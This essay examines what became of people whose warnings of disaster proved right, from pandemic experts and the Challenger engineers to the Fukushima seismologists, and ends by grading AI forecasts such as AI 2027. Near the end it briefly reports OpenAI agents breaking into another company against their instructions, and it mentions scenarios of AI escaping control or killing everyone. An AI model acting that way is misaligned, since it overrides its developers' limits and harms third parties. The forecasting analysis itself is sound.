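Trump returned to office in January 2025 and chose Bhattacharya to run the NIH. The Senate confirmed him in March by 53 votes to 47. Makary became FDA commissioner, and Kulldorff joined the vaccine advisory committee and became its chairman. By July 2026 Bhattacharya was also acting director of the CDC. In an interview that month about a Senate hearing on Fauci, he said Fauci "abused the place of power" he had held (CBS News, *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"*, 2026).

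Of the outsiders considered so far, only Barack Obama rose as high as Bhattacharya after a disputed warning. Bhattacharya owed his rise to his allies. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, shared his anger at the public health agencies, and Republican voters had come to see the lockdowns as an abuse. Trump gave Bhattacharya a job and Biden did not, although Bhattacharya's position on schools was equally correct under both.

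Bhattacharya still ran the NIH in November 2026, when he appointed a permanent head of Fauci's old institute (NIH, *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director*, 2026). His authority has limits. The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Director Bhattacharya Refuses Trump Demand to Cut Harvard Funding, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's reporting that in September he refused Trump's order to cut Harvard's research grants, and that Trump planned a board of political appointees to approve NIH grants. Makary had resigned in May.

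The pandemic office had no staff for about a year. Think Global Health reported that everyone had left by the end of June 2025 and that the administration had not named a director, although the law requires the office to exist. Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert whom several outlets wrongly described as the office's head, worked at the National Security Council and resigned in July 2025.

In early July 2026, with measles spreading at home and a very large Ebola outbreak in Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, to lead the pandemic office. Former officials interviewed for NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* welcomed the appointment but said that nobody could run the office as "an army of one". A White House spokesperson replied that three councils were handling preparedness together. The sequence looks much like the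 cycle of panic and neglect that the monitoring board described in 2019. On November 30 Kennedy announced that Brenner would become acting head of the FDA (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). It is unclear who leads the pandemic office now.

Abroad, the warners' main success is the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted on May 20, 2025. The United States took no part in the vote and left WHO in January 2026. The agreement is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from the samples they send. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what it should require of laboratories and genetic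 databases (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). The new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). A Brazilian negotiator reported considerable progress after two weeks of talks in November (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

### Trust in scientists before and after

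Pollsters have asked about scientists in general and not about the people who gave warnings. But a layperson usually hears a pandemic warning as the view of scientists, so a fall in trust affects warners whatever their own records. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, give the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest:

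| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86% | 82% | 91% |
| April 2020 | 87% | 85% | 91% |
| October 2023 | 73% | 61% | 86% |
| October 2025 | 77% | 65% | 90% |

The Republican and Democratic figures include people who lean towards each party. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists fell in a similar way, from 43% in April 2020 to 29% in October 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

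This loss is real but limited. Yeager's *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows* reports a figure of 78% for all scientists in 2016, so the level was unusually high just before the pandemic and is now close to where it was a decade ago. The gap between the parties has grown much more than the average has fallen.

The critics who took over the health agencies have not gained public trust along with their posts. SSRS (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in the agencies' leaders.

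### Why the warners lost influence

Partisanship best explains the timing and shape of the fall in confidence. Republican confidence dropped by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has barely moved since, while the share of Democrats with at least a fair amount of confidence hardly changed, even though both groups lived through the same pandemic with the same experts on television. The split began before COVID-19, in about 2005 to 2010 according to surveys cited in *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026). The political scientist James Druckman attributes part of it to people changing parties, as religious voters, who tend to trust science less, moved towards the Republicans and graduates moved towards the Democrats.

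But partisanship cannot fully explain the loss of trust in scientists. The share of Democrats with "a great deal" of confidence in scientists fell from 55% in November 2020 to 37% in October 2023. In Britain, where a Conservative government imposed the lockdowns and the opposition supported them, the share of people who trust science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026. Confidence in American police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell over the same period, so the decline for scientists was partly due to a wider loss of trust in institutions.

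Much of the partisan criticism was probably about unpopular measures. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from science, not to the science itself. Republican confidence fell most steeply in 2021, as employers and governments began to require vaccination. But dislike of the rules does not seem enough to explain the decline. Schools stayed closed longest in places that vote Democratic, where confidence held up best, and Republican confidence has recovered only slightly since the rules ended.

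Scientists and officials also made visible mistakes. In March 2020 Fauci said there was no reason for people to walk around in masks, and the CDC recommended them less than a month later. Also in March, WHO announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, six months after the board it had helped to create warned of an airborne pandemic. In 2021 officials suggested that vaccinated people would not catch or spread the virus, but many soon did both. Jamieson thinks scientists lost trust partly because they failed to say that their conclusions might change. This seems right, and it may explain why strong confidence fell among Democrats as well. But errors alone would not have made Republicans lose confidence so much faster than Democrats.

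Fatigue explains little of the gap between the parties, since everyone was tired of the pandemic. It is a much better explanation for the failure to fund preparedness. Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress when the two large preparedness plans failed in 2021 and 2022, and they cut most of the preparedness money from their own spending bill before the Senate failed to pass it. By the spring of 2022, voters were worried about inflation, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and few politicians wanted to talk about another pandemic while people were trying to forget COVID-19.

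## Engineers and scientists whose warnings came true

Party politics strongly influenced which of the people who warned of a pandemic kept an audience. A warning about a rocket joint or a floodwall is less likely to divide voters, and investigators can often establish afterwards whether it was right. One might therefore expect engineers and scientists to get more credit than most people for a correct warning.

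### Clarke and Eddy's catalogue

The best-known collection of such cases is *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke, the former White House official who warned about al-Qaeda, and R.P. Eddy, who had also worked at the National Security Council. They use the term "Cassandra" for an expert whose accurate warning is ignored. Their past cases include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, the rise of Islamic State and Bernie Madoff's investment fraud.

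In a video for Big Think, Clarke says that a Cassandra is a recognized expert who relies on data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said that Cassandras ask other experts to prove them wrong, and nobody can. He and Eddy offer a "Cassandra coefficient", a checklist of 24 factors about the warner, the decision makers, the issue and the critics. In *Warnings*, a review of their book, Garber (2017) notes that an analyst has to weigh these factors subjectively and that the coefficient is not a formula.

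Some of these tests are sensible, such as excluding people who predict a disaster every year and checking whether critics can find anything wrong with the data. But many of the 24 factors explain why officials ignore a warning, not whether it is true. The list includes the warner having an off-putting personality and the event never having happened before, but cranks are often off-putting and often predict unprecedented events. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a professional investor, tried the checklist on the warnings about Madoff. The warner scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, so the reviewer would have given a true warning fairly low priority.

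The book also has the selection problem of any list that starts from disasters. If every Cassandra in it was an expert with data, but so were nine in ten scientists who raised false alarms, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, and passing the test is almost no evidence that a warning is right. Clarke and Eddy discuss a few failed warnings, such as the Y2K bug, but far too few to estimate that share. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who wrongly predicted a pandemic in 1976, would have passed easily. Michael Osterholm would have done badly on the test in 2020 because he had given wrong warnings before, yet his estimate of American COVID-19 deaths was very accurate.

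*Warnings*, a 2017 book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, presents Meredith Whitney as the Cassandra of the 2008 crisis, an expert whose correct warning was ignored. She later forecast mass defaults by American cities, and that forecast had failed years before the book came out. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog objects that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about some company or other.

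The cases are better evidence of how organizations miss warnings than of how often the people who give them are right. Harry Markopolos, who worked out that Madoff was a fraud, took his formulas and charts to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times, and Clarke says the lawyers there did not understand them.

### The seven warnings left open

Clarke and Eddy also examined warnings of seven disasters that had not happened by 2017: a pandemic, rapid sea-level rise, nuclear winter, an asteroid strike, and catastrophes from artificial intelligence, internet-connected devices and gene editing. These warnings are a fairer test because nobody knew whether they would come true. Clarke called the experts who gave them "very likely to be right" in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*.

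The pandemic came within three years. Nuclear winter and a large asteroid strike have not happened, but such events are so rare that their absence is weak evidence about whether the warnings were right. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for it, but this was a scandal, not a catastrophe. Jennifer Doudna, the biologist in the gene-editing chapter, shared a Nobel Prize in 2020 for helping to invent the technique she had warned about.

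Clarke, relying on the climate scientist James Hansen, said at MIT that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. It was then rising by about 4 millimetres a year. To reach even 6 metres by 2075, that rate would have to double about every eight years. In the satellite record it has taken roughly 30 years to double. A sudden collapse of ice sheets could still make the forecast come true, but so far the rise is accelerating much too slowly.

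The AI chapter is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who fears that an AI able to improve itself would quickly escape human control. AI has become much more capable since 2017, and more people share his fear, but the catastrophe has not happened. Bayesian Investor thinks the chapter describes Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well but exaggerates the support for them. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years, but fewer than half did.

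To find future Cassandras, they proposed a National Warning Office in the White House. No president has created one.

### Giuliani and the L'Aquila earthquake

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory in central Italy, seemed to have given a correct warning that was not believed. He measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, because he believed it increases before earthquakes. At the end of March 2009, after months of small tremors around the city of L'Aquila, he warned of a strong earthquake near Sulmona, about 50 kilometres away. Vans with loudspeakers reportedly drove around telling people to leave, but no such earthquake came. The authorities reported him for spreading alarm and made him remove his findings from the internet.

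On April 6 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila and killed 309 people. Newspapers around the world reported that officials had silenced the man who predicted it.

Giuliani had warned the wrong town, and his date was about a week off. Anyone who had left Sulmona for L'Aquila because of his warning might have died in the earthquake. An international commission of earthquake scientists, led by Thomas Jordan, reported in 2011 that at least two of his predictions had been false alarms. It found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. Anyone could feel the tremors, and a series of tremors slightly raises the chance of a large earthquake, so someone who keeps issuing warnings during such a series will occasionally be nearly right without measuring radon. To test his method, Giuliani would have had to specify in advance what radon level would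 justify a warning, then count how often radon reached that level and no earthquake followed.

The officials who rejected Giuliani's prediction were right about radon, but one of them gave the public an equally baseless reassurance. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, said on television that the tremors were favourable because they released energy. In 2012 a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter over the reassurances. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced his sentence. Giuliani gained much attention, including a chance to present his work at a large geophysics conference, but he received no official post, and Italy did not adopt his method.

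### Challenger's two engineers

Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald worked for Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each rocket's segments, and hot gas had been leaking past them since the second flight in 1981. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote an internal memo warning of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life" if the company did not fix the problem.

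The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers told NASA that cold would stiffen the O-rings in the booster rockets and advised against launching below 53°F. The overnight forecast was 18 to 26°F. According to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), NASA officials replied that the engineers could not prove the rings would fail, and that gas had also leaked at 75°F. Brian Russell, one of the engineers, concedes that not all the data supported them, although the damage was far worse in the cold. Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty for a delay. Its executives overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

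The engineers who warned against launching Challenger named the part, the mechanism, the weather and the flight, which made theirs a much better prediction than most famous ones. Their warning was not public before the disaster. It became public because McDonald, who had refused to sign the launch approval, stood up uninvited at a closed hearing of the presidential commission and contradicted a NASA official. Boisjoly then gave the commission his memos.

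Thiokol moved both men to lesser jobs. "They just took my people away," McDonald testified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, told the company it should promote the two men. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, introduced a resolution threatening to bar Thiokol from NASA contracts. The U.S. Army's *Natick hosts engineer who warned of Space Shuttle Challenger disaster* reports that both houses passed it, but Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021) mentions only its introduction. Thiokol gave in and made McDonald a vice president in charge of redesigning the joints, which worked when flights resumed in 1988. He stayed at the company until 2001.

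Boisjoly remembered it differently. In *Post-Disaster Treatment* (Online Ethics Center), written not long afterwards, he says that McDonald only got his old job back, that the announced promotion was for show, and that other managers directed the redesign. Both accounts may be partly right, since McDonald's real promotion could have come after the period Boisjoly describes.

They agree that Boisjoly did much worse. A Thiokol executive scolded him for airing "the company's dirty laundry", and he learned that the same executive had secretly ordered staff to keep him away from NASA. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly* quotes an obituary that describes his headaches, double vision and depression. He later received a prize for scientific freedom from the American Association for the Advancement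 of Science, worked as a forensic engineer, and gave more than 300 lectures on ethics, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger*.

The two men had the same employer and the same protectors in Washington, so these cannot explain why they fared differently. McDonald was more senior, and he had not handed over the most damaging documents. Congress could force Thiokol to restore a job title, but Boisjoly's colleagues could still refuse to speak to him. Thiokol also needed a leader for the redesign whom NASA and Congress would trust, and McDonald was an obvious choice because he had refused to sign.

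Some of the people who had dismissed the warning also faced consequences, unlike most of the officials who opposed Brooksley Born. NASA reassigned Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and Stanley Reinartz, who had not told his superiors of the engineers' objections. George Hardy retired early. NASA also changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections would reach the launch team. But after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators again found that organizational barriers had kept safety information from the people who needed it.

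### Van Heerden and the New Orleans levees

Ivor van Heerden was deputy director of the hurricane centre at Louisiana State University. On October 29, 2004, ten months before Katrina, he described in an interview for NOVA's *The Man Who Predicted Katrina* how a slow Category 3 storm passing west of New Orleans could flood the city above the rooftops. He pointed out that about 57,000 families there had no car. At an exercise that July, he had presented his computer models to federal and state officials, some of whom scoffed.

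Katrina took a more easterly path and killed between about 1,400 and 1,800 people, far fewer than the 60,000 that consultants had estimated for the exercise. But van Heerden's warning about people who could not get out was right, and two days before the storm his team's model showed much of eastern New Orleans under water. The *Times-Picayune* published the result, which probably persuaded some people to leave.

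The central city flooded mainly because floodwalls collapsed, which the models did not cover. In October 2005 van Heerden told NOVA that everyone had been "lulled into a sense of security" by the Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that built the walls, though some of the designs had worried him. Ten years later he told The Lens, a New Orleans news site, that after seeing the levees he had realized they would probably fail. He may have remembered his private worries as more definite than they were.

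LSU was proud of the prediction and gave van Heerden a university cap and T-shirt to wear on television. The trouble began in September 2005, when he told the *Washington Post* that the flooding came from a "catastrophic structural failure", which meant that the Corps was to blame. The American Association of University Professors later investigated how LSU had treated him. Its *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (2011) recounts how two vice chancellors told him in November 2005 that his interviews were hurting LSU's chances of federal money. Administrators hoping for up to $350 million wrote to each other about making sure that officials knew "the difference between Ivor and the rest of LSU".

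Van Heerden had official support for a time. The state transport department put him in charge of its investigation of the levees, and he testified to the Senate. He says that LSU tried to fire him early on but that Governor Kathleen Blanco's office stopped it. Blanco left office in January 2008, and in April 2009 LSU told him, without giving a reason, that his next contract would be his last.

The AAUP's report is not neutral, since the AAUP exists to defend professors and LSU refused to be interviewed because van Heerden was suing it. Some colleagues thought he published too few journal articles, and his department had split seven to seven over renewing his contract in 2008. But the emails make it hard to believe that publications were the main reason. In 2013 LSU settled for $435,000, and FIRE, a free-speech organization, puts LSU's total cost at close to $1 million.

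Raymond Seed of the University of California, Berkeley, who led another investigation, also blamed the floodwalls' design. The AAUP quotes him as writing that Berkeley had come under similar pressure and "simply rebuffed" it. Seed kept his job, but Berkeley did not depend on the Corps to rebuild its region, and van Heerden still had no tenure after 17 years at LSU.

The Corps eventually accepted that its floodwalls had failed, and Congress paid about $14.5 billion for a stronger system, including gates at the mouths of the drainage canals, which van Heerden had called for in 2005. He can't take the credit for the gates, because the Corps had preferred them decades earlier but local agencies had opposed them. He gained plenty of lasting attention, and a National Geographic series featured him in July 2025, according to American Press' *Hurricane Katrina's wounds reopened in 'Race Against Time'*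 (2025). But he never again held an official role in protecting New Orleans.

### The seismologists after Fukushima

In July 2002 a Japanese government committee published an earthquake forecast that the seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki had played a central part in preparing. According to the Japan Times' *State ignored predictions 10 years before 3/11 tsunami, says seismologist* (2016), the forecast gave a 20% chance that an earthquake as big as the one that caused a huge tsunami in 1896 would strike somewhere near the Japan Trench within 30 years. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) used the forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was protected against less than 6 metres. TEPCO asked for more study and built no new defences. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and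 three reactors melted down.

Shimazaki had published a probability, which few people famous for their warnings do. A 20% chance over 30 years implies only about 6% in the first nine, so one tsunami cannot show that 20% was right, but it is strong evidence against anyone who treated the risk as negligible. The earthquake was much larger than the committee had forecast. Japan's Supreme Court cited this in 2022 when it found the government not liable, reasoning that a seawall built for the predicted tsunami would probably not have prevented the accident. Shimazaki blames the company, complaining in The New York Times' *Nuclear Disaster in Japan Was Avoidable, Critics Contend* (2012) that "they completely ignored me in order to save Tepco money".

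Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned in 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster, and described quite accurately how one might unfold, though he was mainly worried about a different plant, Hamaoka. Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer who later ran the government's safety commission, dismissed him as "a nobody in nuclear engineering", according to Beyond Nuclear's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission head dismissed seismologist* (2011). After an earthquake damaged another plant in 2007, Ishibashi called on parliament in *Why Worry?* (2007) to investigate nuclear safety policy.

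Parliament did so four years later and made him a member of its inquiry. The inquiry's report, NAIIC (2012), blamed collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. But parliament had passed the law creating a new regulator a few weeks before the report came out.

Shimazaki gained more power than anyone else in these cases. When the Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, he became its deputy chairman and led its reviews of earthquake risk. His panel found that a fault under a reactor at Tsuruga was probably active, and in 2024 the authority refused to let that reactor restart, its first refusal under the new rules.

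Shimazaki lost his power when he left the authority in 2014 after one two-year term. Power companies and their allies in parliament had complained that he was too strict. In 2016 he publicly criticized the authority's assessment of earthquake risks (Reuters, *Former Japan nuclear regulator lashes out over earthquake standards*, 2016). His former colleagues checked the calculation for one plant and kept their estimate. He had been right about the tsunami, but they correctly did not take this as proof that he was right about the new formula.

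### A tenant's warning at Grenfell Tower

Edward Daffarn had no scientific credentials. He lived on the 16th floor of Grenfell Tower, a public housing block in west London, and wrote a blog with another local resident, Francis O'Connor. On November 20, 2016, they wrote that only a catastrophic event would expose the incompetence of their landlord, which managed the borough council's housing, and that the most likely such event was a serious fire in a tower block. They had complained about fire safety for years. In 2013 a council lawyer had claimed that the blog amounted to defamation and harassment.

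On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell killed 72 people. Daffarn escaped through the smoke. The blog had named the danger, the landlord and the kind of building, but not the main cause, the flammable cladding that contractors had recently fixed to the outside. It was also very angry and made many accusations, so officials could easily dismiss it. The public inquiry reported in 2024 that the landlord had regarded residents like Daffarn as militant troublemakers.

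Daffarn became one of the best-known voices of Grenfell United, a group of survivors and bereaved families. He testified to the inquiry and sat on the charity Shelter's commission on social housing, which had no official power. The group campaigned for the Social Housing (Regulation) Act of 2023, which gave the regulator stronger powers to inspect landlords and act on tenants' complaints. The campaign influenced policy, and the Act came close to what the blog had demanded. But much of the group's moral authority came from the deaths, and it might well have had the same success if nobody had predicted the fire.

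### When employees expose fraud

Boisjoly and van Heerden got into trouble more for what they disclosed after the disasters than for what they had predicted. This makes them whistleblowers, people who reveal wrongdoing that has already happened. A whistleblower's claim is usually easier to check than a forecast because the documents exist, and being right depends much less on luck. If employers punished people who gave warnings only because they doubted them, whistleblowers with good evidence should be safe.

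*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities because they had exposed the fraud.

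There were at most a few dozen such employees, and that figure is based largely on their own claims. It also leaves out everyone who stayed anonymous, and people who expected the worst retaliation had the most reason to do so. By contrast, journalists who broke fraud stories were exposing organizations they didn't work for, and they tended to move on to better jobs than comparable colleagues.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered, which matters most in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Boisjoly sued Thiokol under the same law, but a judge dismissed the case in 1988.

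### Who punished them and who hired them

The cases line up fairly well with who employed the warner and whether anyone had a new job to fill:

| | Employer | Outside protector | New work to be done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly | Company at fault | Commission and Congress | Redesign, but the company kept him out | Left on sick leave |
| McDonald | Company at fault | Commission and Congress | Redesign of the joints | Vice president |
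| Van Heerden | University seeking federal money | Governor, until 2008 | State investigation, then none | Lost his job |
| Shimazaki | Retired professor | None needed | New regulator | Deputy chairman |
| Ishibashi | Retired professor | None needed | Parliamentary inquiry | Member |
| Daffarn | Not employed by the landlord | None needed | None with official power | Campaigner |

Who employed the warners best explains which of them were punished. Nobody at TEPCO could dismiss the two professors, and Daffarn's landlord did not pay his salary. Outside protectors helped only while they were paying attention or in office, and they were better at saving a job than at creating one. Warners gained real authority when an organization needed their knowledge and could not credibly appoint the people who had ignored them. Japan had abolished its old nuclear regulators, so it needed seismologists whom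 the public would not see as friends of the industry. The Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, survived Katrina and rebuilt the levees with its own staff.

Six well-known cases cannot prove this, and standing before the disaster also mattered. Shimazaki was one of Japan's leading seismologists long before 2011. Clarke and Eddy chose a different Cassandra for Fukushima, Yukinobu Okamura, who told a government panel in 2009 that TEPCO was ignoring a huge tsunami that had struck the same coast in 869. His warning was at least as pointed as Shimazaki's and came closer to the event, but he was less eminent and gained no comparable post.

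## What AI forecasters put on record and how it has held up

The engineers who opposed *Challenger*'s launch named a part, a temperature and a flight, and the flight took place the next morning. People who warn about AI mostly fear something further off, such as a system that escapes human control and kills a great many people. That has not happened, so nobody can yet say whether they were right. But many of them have published predictions about smaller matters, such as test scores, company revenues and what AI agents would be able to do by a certain month, and the dates for many of these predictions have now passed.

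### What makes an AI prediction checkable

A checkable prediction has a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether it came true. Someone other than its author should grade it. The table compares two made-up predictions about the same kind of AI failure, both dated January 2026.

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | AI agents could get out of control | An AI agent will break into another company's computers against its developer's instructions |
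| Date | "Soon" | By December 31, 2026 |
| Probability | None | 30% |
| Grader | Anyone who wants to claim credit | A panel named in advance |
| Brier score if it happens | None | 0.49 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | None | 0.09 |

OpenAI's agents broke into another company that summer against their instructions, so the precise forecaster would score 0.49, much better than the 0.90 of a rival who had said 5%. The vague forecaster could claim complete success, and would have lost nothing if the year had passed without such an incident.

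Even a carefully worded forecast can be open to dispute. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. One of the 20% predictions was that AI would write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes how she graded the predictions in August. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but readers told her that it could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considered the prediction beaten "in spirit". Her score on it, where lower is better, is 0.64 if the prediction counts as having come true and 0.04 if it does not.

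At that point two of her 80% predictions had clearly come true, a third probably had, a fourth looked likely to come true by December, and the fifth was unclear. None of the 20% predictions had come true, except perhaps the one about mathematics. A well-calibrated forecaster would get similar results, though ten predictions are too few to be sure.

### The record of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo has the most closely watched record of any AI forecaster. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that this essay led OpenAI to hire him a year later. If so, the forecast got him a job before most of it had been tested. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a research group.

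In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might automate its own development during 2027 and become superhuman. In one ending, it kills everyone. Alexander's arguments about how to judge people who give warnings now apply to his own forecast. The group later added a note saying that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for this change, but had thought it would more likely than not come later. If 2027 passes without it, readers who took the title as a firm date would judge them too harshly.

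In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the first nine months of its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a speed, where 1 means that progress kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that it went half as fast. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the forecasters expected it to reach $500 billion about two months later. It took about six months, or roughly a third of the predicted speed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

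The authors estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The authors averaged by category instead so that computing power would not dominate, which made their record look worse.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they also dropped some old predictions from the count, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, among them the missed SWE-bench prediction. The two figures therefore cover different sets of predictions, and some of the apparent improvement may come from that change. They called public interest in AI their biggest error, because they had expected many more Americans to name technology as the country's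 most important problem. They had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which it had not done.

Grading forecasts by pace is more lenient than checking whether each prediction came true by its date. Progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted speed would count as a miss under the date test. Pace is more useful to someone planning for what comes next, but it can make a late forecast sound nearly right.

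The forecasters' expectations changed a good deal in the meantime. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The press covered the change, for example in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027.

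*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, published on November 10, calculates that AI's effect on its own development is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The calculation uses an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and METR's guess that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, and the comparison covers one measure rather than the whole scenario. The result also suggests that the forecasters had underestimated this effect. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

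A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors also tracks 53 of its predictions, using AI agents to gather evidence and personally approving each verdict. In a 2026 tally, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine were not yet testable. That is a success rate of 51% for all 53 predictions, or 87% for the 31 with a clear verdict. The consultant also has a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as "on track" or "emerging".

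### Other scorecards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that companies would spend enormous sums on computing, and that the US government would take over the effort to build advanced AI. A scorecard made two years later, with much help from Claude, rates three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade, when in fact Chinese developers were releasing such models only three to six months behind the best American ones.

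The verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction shifted within months. He had sketched a path on which one big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. In March another AI-assisted review called revenue his clearest miss. By July the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were together earning at that rate, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Neither had reached it alone, so his figure was about right only for the two combined.

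Surveys avoid part of the selection problem, because everyone answers the same questions and the organizers keep all the answers. At the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

| | Starting level | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
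|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score about 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
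| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents forecast test scores well but did much worse on revenue and public concern, where they had less data to extrapolate from. They were a fair sample of the people who worry about AI, since most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest itself and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

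The longest-running of these records is the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its predictions were most accurate about what companies would do and least accurate about geopolitics and investment. The report is strict about dates, stating that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". It acknowledges that grading its own predictions takes judgement, so it publishes a reason for every verdict and advises suspicion of the partial hits.

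Their 48% success rate is hard to interpret because the predictions carry no probabilities. Getting half right would be poor if the forecasters had been nearly sure each time, but excellent if they had been picking events with a one in ten chance. They say most of their predictions were long shots, but nobody can confirm this because they didn't write down any probabilities beforehand.

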